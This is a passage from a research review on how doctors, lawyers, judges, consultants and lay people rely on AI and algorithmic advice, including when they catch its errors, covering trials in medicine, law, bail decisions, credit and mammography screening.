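A later trial had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, such as what to test or treat next. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so the gain did not come from accepting GPT-4's answers in a hurry.

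Neither trial planted errors in the model's advice, so high scores don't show that doctors could have caught them. In the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, doctors scored much lower when half of the recommendations contained serious errors. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and doctors who follow a better model's advice would probably score higher.

### Law students with research tools and reasoning models

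Legal work, unlike a diagnosis, has no single right answer, so researchers usually ask lawyers to grade it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analyses improved only slightly and inconsistently. Graders didn't know which students had used GPT-4.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a similar trial with two more advanced tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that finds relevant legal sources and bases its answers on them. The trial, in late 2024, included 127 students from two US law schools. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The assignments included an email to a client,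 a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint.

The main results in the table come from *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), a LawNext article on the first version of the study.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of six assignments | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% |
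| Invented material in the finished work | 11 instances | 3 instances |

Students without AI made about as many such errors as those with Vincent AI, according to the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Students used each tool on about 250 assignments, so invented material was uncommon with either. But trained law students left 11 instances in their work with o1-preview, even though checking citations is routine in law.

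Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. There was little evidence that the work became more accurate, except when students used o1-preview for assignments about a single document they had been given. Clients may therefore trust a well-organised memo too readily, as people did with long explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

Both tools are now old. In a more recent comparison, reported by Stanford University (2026), law professors judged answers to 40 contract law questions without knowing who wrote them. AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor.

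### When better students gain less

Several trials found that weaker students gained more from AI than stronger ones, contrary to what might be expected if expertise helped people use it. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not their essays. Students near the bottom of the class did better with it, while those near the top did worse.

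Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran a newer trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, with about 100 law students. The students used several legal sources to summarize a rule from an obscure part of property law, and half of them did so with AI. Their summaries were 50% to 70% better than those written without it. All the students then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI. Those who had used AI earlier still did better, so it had not stopped them from learning the rule.

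At the end, everyone used AI to revise their analysis. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 20 minutes. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Some students who had just written a good analysis apparently let the AI replace parts of it.

Luck could also explain these results. An unusually good draft is partly the result of luck, so a second version would tend to score lower even if the AI had no effect, and an unusually bad one would tend to score higher. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no comparison group to separate this effect from the AI's. The results are still a reason not to assume that people who can write a good analysis will recognise when an AI is making it worse, particularly when they are in a hurry.

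### Advice that comes with the evidence

Some tools let professionals use their expertise more directly by showing where each recommendation comes from. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built one for courts in Los Angeles, which they describe in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can rule in the company's favour by default, but only if the paperwork meets certain requirements. For example, it must show who has owned the debt, and the company must have sued within four years of the last payment.

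A case file averages about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The tool shows whether each requirement is met and highlights the relevant sentence or table in the file. The researchers designed it this way partly because of Fok and Weld's work on explanations that people can check.

In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, and 25.9% faster, than those who did not. The tool helped most with requirements that meant searching many pages, where errors fell by as much as 62%. For these requirements, checking an answer is much quicker than finding it, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' large mazes.

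The trial compared the whole tool with no AI, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the highlighted evidence. Highlighting may also be unable to reveal some errors. If the tool marks a document as missing, the student still has to search the file to be sure. The students had more time than court staff do, and people under more pressure might skip the check.

### A judge with risk scores

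Judges at bail hearings face a different problem, because nobody can look up the right answer. They must predict whether a person will return to court and whether they will commit a new crime. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score and recommendation at randomly chosen hearings. A simple formula calculates the score from the person's age and criminal history.

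The researchers calculated the recommendation for every hearing, including those where the judge didn't see it. The percentages below come from their counts of 943 hearings without the score and 948 with it.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

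The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before. The judge's decisions did not become more accurate.

When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done with a signature bond, so the researchers cannot count the people who faced cash bail needlessly. But because the hearings were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. If fewer of these people got signature bonds in one group, more of them must have faced cash bail there. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

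They also calculated that following the formula in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have made decisions worse. The judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, and these results suggest that this was better than accepting them all.

One trial in one county can't show what other judges would do. But *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

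### Consultants on a task that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports one of the first large trials of language models with professionals. It tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers worked. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write good prompts. They received no feedback on their answers during the task.

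Some of the consultants developed and marketed an imaginary product, a task GPT-4 was good at. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality.

Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, they had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with details from interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60.0% of those with GPT-4 and the overview.

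Assuming GPT-4 never helped anyone with this case, it misled about one in six of the consultants who would otherwise have been right. Among those who had the overview, it misled almost three in ten. Most consultants still solved the case, so their expertise protected them to some extent, but the training didn't help and may have made things worse. As in Rismani and colleagues' experiment with a writing assistant, people learned about the tool but not when to reject its output.

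Both tasks looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants had no obvious sign that GPT-4 was suited to one and not the other. The experiment was in 2023, and current models can do much that GPT-4 couldn't, so it is more useful as evidence of how professionals respond to a convincing wrong answer than as an example of what AI gets wrong now.

### Auditors and bankers

Auditors, by contrast, may rely on AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) asked auditors to review a company's estimate of a hard-to-value figure. The auditors received evidence contradicting the estimate from either their firm's AI system or a human specialist. The evidence was otherwise the same, but auditors who got it from the AI proposed smaller corrections. The difference was larger when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective information.

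These auditors gave the same evidence less weight because it came from an AI, rather than because they had found something wrong with it. Accepting less of the AI's advice didn't mean they could spot its errors, and it could leave a mistake in a company's accounts that the AI had correctly identified.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with AI advice that a human banker could overrule. The advice was no worse when a banker had the final say, and customers were more likely to follow it, though not because they expected it to be better. A banker's involvement can therefore change how much customers rely on AI advice even when they learn nothing about its errors.

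### Whether experience helps people spot errors

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, some with experts and some with the general public. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were much better when the task was to create something, such as a text. This fits the difference between the consultants' results on product ideas and the radiologists' results on diagnoses.

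The meta-analysis also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The radiologists fit the second pattern. The bail trial fits the first less well, because the judge was better than the formula but made no fewer errors after seeing it. The consultants with the difficult business case don't fit at all, since they did worse with GPT-4 than without it. Most of the experiments predate current language models, which are better than people at many more tasks, so the second pattern may have become more common.

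Having information that the AI lacks may matter more than a professional's general skill. The judge could consider details of a case that the formula left out, and did better than the formula. Radiologists improved when they saw a patient's clinical history, which their AI didn't have, but not when they saw the AI's reading of the same X-ray. Asking "What information do I have about this case that the AI lacks?" can give a professional a specific reason to overrule it, and a patient can ask the same question about their other medicines.

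Most of these experiments cannot separate better judgement from general caution, because they report the quality of the final work rather than how often people accepted right and wrong advice. They also rarely have beginners and experienced professionals do the same task. The auditors discounted AI advice without having found an error, and the radiologists gave good evidence too little weight. Professional experience clearly can lower acceptance of AI advice, but there is less evidence that it makes people good at recognising an AI's mistakes when the AI has seen the same information as they have.

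Experience with an AI's errors may differ from experience in a field. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 undergraduate law students about invented court cases in AI answers. Students who had seen several averaged 4.2 out of 5 for how carefully they checked AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. Seeing mistakes may have made students more careful, but careful students are also more likely to discover that a case doesn't exist. The students who had never seen an invented case may have accepted some without noticing.

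## Experiments with the public seeking medical, legal and financial advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache, an eviction or a pension can't judge the answer as a doctor, lawyer or banker could, and they know little about when AI fails. They can end up with a bad decision in three ways:

- Asking badly: the patient leaves out something important, such as how suddenly the headache began, and the chatbot's answer fits a different illness.
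- Failing to recognise a wrong answer: the patient describes everything, the chatbot wrongly replies that the headache can wait, and the patient believes it.
- Having no better option: the patient doubts the reply but has no doctor to call and no idea what else to do.

Knowing when AI fails could help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others, so it matters how much damage each does.

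### Models alone and with users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to assess medical scenarios as if they had the symptoms themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

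| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that they named one just under half the time.

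Some of the gap between the models and their users comes from the scoring. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions raised the chance of being right, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The models are also old, because the experiment ran between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but that may not help their users much. Bean and colleagues found that a model's scores on related medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used it.

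Transcripts of the conversations show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of cases on average, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Users then failed to adopt many of the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

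A rough calculation shows which loss was larger. Users named a relevant condition in about a third of cases, or half as often as the models mentioned one. If they had told the models everything and still adopted half of the right suggestions, they would have reached about 46%, roughly level with the people who had no model. If they had asked no better but adopted every right suggestion, they would have reached 69%. (This assumes that users' right answers all came from the model, which won't always be true.)

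### Asking badly

Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which restricted what the model could suggest.

Most tests of medical chatbots do not have patients enter their own symptoms. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* covers four studies of how well language models advise people on where to seek care, and none of the four had patients do this. When a user reads that a chatbot is 90% accurate, the figure may therefore come from a test in which the chatbot was given all the relevant facts.

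A better mental model of the chatbot could partly fix this. A patient who knows that the answer depends on details the chatbot hasn't asked about can describe the headache fully and then ask what else it needs to know. The French pupils in Clerc and colleagues' workshop learned to ask such follow-up questions. But a patient can know that details matter without knowing which ones. Someone who doesn't know that a sudden start is a warning sign may describe last week's cold at length and never mention that the headache began suddenly.

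Doctors deal with this by asking the questions themselves, and a chatbot can do the same. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that led people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The study was open to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, and more of the agents' users said they felt prepared. The study did not test whether anyone made a better medical decision.

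Asking a chatbot good questions may not be enough to improve people's decisions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany descriptions of symptoms written by real patients. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, read advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom app called Ada, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so the advice did not depend on how well participants could phrase a question. The share of right choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with the early 2024 version of ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%.

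Most of the difference came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Ada raised the share of these cases that people judged correctly from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. The paper also reports how often people rejected wrong advice and adopted right advice, but those counts don't fit its other results. It counts 170 Ada users who started out wrong and then received right advice, but according to its other results only about 141 started out wrong.

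*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested a chatbot that let people choose only from set questions. Participants picked a savings account with the help of a question-and-answer page, the chatbot or both. Those who had only the chatbot were worse at picking the right account than those who had the page. Many of them barely used the chatbot, but even those who used it a lot did worse. Because the questions were already written, they couldn't word one badly, but they could still miss the one that mattered, whereas the page listed the questions together.

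### Failing to recognise a wrong answer

Two people in Bean and colleagues' experiment sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Both had asked well enough, and the second person had no obvious way to tell that the reply was wrong.

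Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well lay readers notice errors in AI medical answers. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from a medical advice website and asked four doctors whether each answer was accurate. The doctors rated 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 people read a mix of GPT-3's answers and answers doctors had written on the website, without knowing the source of each.

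| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, readers distinguished high-accuracy AI answers from low-accuracy ones with a sensitivity of about 0.5, and they leaned very strongly towards accepting both. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between the three kinds of answer. In another of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and they were right about half the time.

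Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been more accurate than their label suggested. An answer got the label if most of the four doctors said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, even if none of them thought it was wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. Shekar and colleagues found that doctors who knew the source gave the AI answers lower scores, while other doctors who didn't know it scored AI and human answers about the same. The experiment also used GPT-3, which is several generations old. It is still good evidence that readers found doubtful medical answers almost as convincing as sound ones.

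A short explanation can make people prefer the better advice, at least when only the better advice has one. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), an exploratory study in urban India, 11% of participants strongly preferred a chatbot that gave accurate but less welcome advice. After the researchers added an explanation that fitted the situation, such as why an injection was not a good idea, 43% strongly preferred the accurate chatbot. This doesn't show that participants became better at spotting errors, because earlier experiments found that explanations also make people accept more wrong answers.

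### Legal advice from GPT-4o and from lawyers

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied legal advice with 288 people in the UK. GPT-4o and three lawyers each answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants read half of the answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

| | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
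|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but there was no reliable difference when they did. In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether each answer came from a lawyer or a language model. They did only a little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 (0.5 is chance).

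GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and people may have preferred them because they mistook complicated language for quality. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o often sounded sure, while lawyers tend to hedge.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, so the preference for GPT-4o isn't necessarily over-reliance. Some of the published examples show how a lay reader could miss an error. One person asked about a father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and explained what the section supposedly forbids. The lawyer concluded that the ticket was probably issued under a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained the possible fine. Someone who doesn't know the law can't see the problem in GPT-4o's reply, because the mistake was already in the question.

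A mental model of AI failure is best suited to correcting this kind of failure. A person who knows that chatbots sometimes accept a false premise can look up the section on the ticket, even if the reply seems sensible. Knowing this helps them decide what to check, which takes much less legal knowledge than judging the reply. However, none of these experiments on medical or legal advice taught people how chatbots fail, so the evidence that doing so would help people seeking such advice comes from other tasks.

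### Spotting errors in credit decisions

The FCA tested whether explanations help consumers notice errors in automated decisions about them. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions. The decisions came from a decision tree, a simple algorithm that sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no rules. Two were correct, and three were wrongful rejections:

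- The algorithm used incorrect data, a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- It relied on one fact, a debt collection account, and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

All participants read that the algorithm could make mistakes. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which data it had used and how much each item mattered, and one of these groups also saw the algorithm's exact rule. The table compares the first group with the group that saw the rule.

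| Share who judged the decision correctly | List of data | Full explanation with rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 93% |
| Incorrect data | 92% | 93% |
| Relied on one fact | 77% | 59% |
| Failed to consider relevant facts | 51% | 31% |

People with the full explanation accepted correct decisions about as often as the others but accepted many more of the wrong ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart. They also felt more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and more of them could name the fact that most influenced the algorithm. Rismani and colleagues found much the same with a writing assistant.

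Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and didn't ask whether the rule made sense. Incorrect data was easy to spot because people could compare it with the applicant's profile. To notice the other errors, people had to realize that an algorithm can follow its rule perfectly and still be wrong because the rule leaves something out. That idea can be explained briefly, and teaching it might prevent this failure, but a general warning about mistakes evidently didn't convey it to everyone.

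Three of the five decisions in the experiment were wrong, a far higher share than a real lender would get wrong, so participants may have been more willing than usual to challenge decisions. A rejection also counted as wrong if it conflicted with the FCA's own simplified predictions, but a cautious lender might reasonably have rejected the applicant with a debt collection account.

### Pension advice without a right answer

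Many financial questions have no single right answer, because people differ in how much risk they want. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among eleven investment products. Participants then saw an AI-recommended portfolio and could change their own. A bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

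The researchers showed each person one of two recommendations, chosen at random. From the same table of products, GPT-4 Turbo had produced a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one. The risky portfolio's expected return was 3.12 percentage points higher, but its returns varied much more.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people changed their portfolio. Almost all of them moved towards the AI's portfolio, by about half the distance on average. Across everyone, including those who changed nothing, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. A short written rationale made no detectable difference. People therefore took on more or less risk depending on which model's advice they saw, but they got no detectable improvement in return for the risk they took.

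Neither portfolio was wrong for everyone, so the usual measures of over-reliance don't apply. It would help savers to know that the AI could easily have recommended something else. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same request 100 times, the most common portfolio appeared only 16 times. A saver who asks several times and gets different portfolios learns that the choice depends on something the AI hasn't established, such as how much risk they can afford.

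People also misjudged their own portfolios. Afterwards, 27% said that their first portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk than the AI's, but by the researchers' calculation this was true of only 3%. Those who said this moved less towards the AI's advice. Knowing more about the AI's errors would not correct this mistake, because it was about their own portfolios.

### Having no better option

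In most of these experiments, participants lost nothing by doubting the AI. Those in Bean and colleagues' study could choose an ambulance without having to wait for one, and those in the FCA's could challenge a decision with a click. Real users often have worse alternatives to relying on AI. One person asked a legal question because a builder seemed about to knock down their neighbour's house that morning without permission. GPT-4o could reply almost at once, but the lawyers in the experiment often took days or weeks.

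The acceptance threshold shows how this changes the value of knowing when AI fails. The earlier formula assumed that rejecting an answer leaves the user with 0. If rejecting it leaves them with a loss of *R* instead, accepting pays when

*p* > (*L* − *R*) / (*G* + *L*)

With the earlier stakes of 4 and 16 cents, the threshold for accepting an answer is an 80% chance that it is right if rejecting it costs nothing, and a 50% chance if rejecting it costs 6 cents. Suppose a user learns that the AI is right only 70% of the time on planning law. Someone who can wait for a lawyer at no cost should now reject its answer, but someone who would lose 6 cents by waiting should still accept it, so learning the AI's accuracy doesn't change what they should do.

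For medical questions, the fallback is usually a doctor. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used ChatGPT or Ada, and some who felt overwhelmed or confused by the advice decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Seeing a doctor is a sensible response to doubt, but some patients can't get an appointment. A mental model of AI failure can help them recognize that the chatbot may be wrong, but they still need a better source of advice, such as a nurse line that answers at night.

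## Records of AI use in hospitals, courts and lending

In most experiments, researchers know the right answer to every case. Hospitals, courts and lenders usually learn it for only some cases, and their own decisions determine which ones. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant it released committed a new crime, but not whether a defendant it jailed would have done so. This selection problem makes real decisions harder to interpret than experiments. But these decisions have real consequences, and the people making them have often worked with the same system for years.

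### A mammography trial in which a score chose the number of readers

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram in case one misses a cancer. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, who were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read by the usual two readers or with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and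 two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. The first row of the table comes from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
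| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also did 44.2% less reading.

This trial largely avoids the selection problem because the researchers also counted cancers that doctors later diagnosed in women whose mammograms had looked clear. The shares in the third row are the cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers, or 6.4 out of 7.95 for the AI group.

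However, such a share can rise even if few of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save some women's lives and lead others to have treatment they didn't need. The gain was in invasive cancers, which makes the result more encouraging, but these figures can't show how many women were helped or treated unnecessarily.

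The radiologists did not have to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. A 44% cut in readings means that each mammogram had about 1.1 readings on average instead of two, so roughly one in nine got a second reader. In the study of software versions, the version used in the Swedish trial gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, these cancers were about 50 times as common among mammograms that scored 10 as among the rest. A second reading takes about the same work for every mammogram, so it is most useful where a missed cancer is most likely.

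A similar arrangement could help the patient with the headache. If a clinic's chatbot passed every message about a sudden headache to a nurse, the patient would get a check even without knowing when the chatbot fails.

The Swedish result contrasts with Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities became no more accurate. Those radiologists had to combine the AI's judgement with their own in every case, and the researchers concluded that most cases should instead go to either the AI or a radiologist. The Swedish procedure made part of that choice for the radiologists. But the trial tested the scores and the help with finding cancers together, so it can't show how much the choice of readers contributed.

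Evidence from South Korea suggests that the procedure isn't the whole explanation. One radiologist reads each mammogram there, and the review reports that radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, which conflicts more clearly with the experiment. One possible reason is that AI advice is easier to combine with screening for a single disease than with judging many conditions on a chest X-ray.

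How well the Swedish rule works also depends on the software version. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, so a hospital that kept the same rule would send more of them to two readers. But both versions gave a score of 10 to about 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings, so the rule would have sent more than half of those to a single reader. Someone has to check after each update whether the rule still works, but one team at the hospital can do this for all the radiologists.

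### Overriding advice and losing practice

Elsewhere in medicine, doctors usually decide for themselves when to depart from standard advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, summarise two studies of how people follow medical guidelines. One found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many of the doctors decided no better than chance. The other found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. The number of overrides alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are being careless or using their expertise.

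Both studies are about written guidelines, but computer alerts raise the same difficulty. Suppose a doctor dismisses an alert that warns against combining two medicines, and the patient is fine. The alert may still have been correct, since most risky combinations don't harm every patient. If the doctor changes the prescription instead, nobody learns whether the original one would have caused harm.

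Doctors also need to keep the skills that let them notice a wrong recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. Colonoscopy is also the source of a much-discussed warning about lost skills. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres began to use AI routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

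One explanation is that doctors who had become used to the AI searched less carefully without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign the examinations, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The finding resembles that of Vicente and Matute's experiment, in which people who had used a biased AI did worse without it. In the Minnesota trial, by contrast, law students who had used AI did better on a later task without it, but they were learning something new, whereas the doctors could lose a skill they already had.

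If skills fade, the advice to "overrule the AI when you know better" becomes less useful over time. A doctor could remember exactly where the AI fails and still be less able to find what it missed.

### What judges did with risk scores

Judges can overrule a risk score, and the Dane County trial shows the results unusually clearly. The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of the 948 hearings where the judge saw it. In 162 of these, the judge gave a signature bond when the formula recommended cash bail, so the court could see whether the person then missed a hearing or committed a crime. In the other 70, the judge required cash bail against the recommendation, so the court had no such evidence.

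Anyone judging the overrides by their visible results would therefore see mainly the lenient ones, and the judge could look wise even if all 70 harsher decisions were mistakes. Random assignment let Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this problem when they compared the judge's decisions with and without the score. They could calculate only a range of results for a court that always followed the formula. Even at the favourable end of that range, the formula did worse than the judge on missed hearings and new violent crimes.

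Angelova and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a large city in the eastern United States. Judges there had long received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they often overrode the recommendation. The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same number of people. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer of them reoffend.

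Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those miss a hearing or commit a new crime. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the judge also released 70 of these, the records show how those 70 behaved, but not how the other ten would have behaved if the judge had not detained them.

Other judges' decisions can provide an estimate. Cases go to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees similar defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. The researchers looked at how misconduct among low-scoring defendants changed from the strictest judge to the most lenient, then extended that trend to estimate how much misconduct there would be if judges released all of these defendants. If the estimate for the algorithm's 80 is 11, the judge's overrides added two cases of misconduct.

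By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Across all judges, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit.

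The experiments with professionals seemed to support advising people to ask what information they have that the AI lacks. The weaker judges had such information too, but it made their decisions worse. The advice should also include asking whether the information helps predict the outcome. The patient's two other medicines clearly affect whether a painkiller is safe, but a neighbour's frightening story about a headache is probably not much evidence about the patient's own.

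The two sets of results may be less contradictory than they look. The Dane County trial followed one judge, who could belong to the skilled minority. The formula also recommended cash bail much more often than the judge required it, and most of its extra errors were needless cash bail recommendations. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm could not do worse just by being stricter. If a formula ranks people by risk quite well but has its cut-off in the wrong place, a judge may be right to overrule many of its recommendations without being better at predicting who will offend.

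### Reasons to follow a score besides its accuracy

Judges also have reasons to follow or reject a recommendation that are unrelated to whether it is likely to be right. Newspapers may report on a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble.

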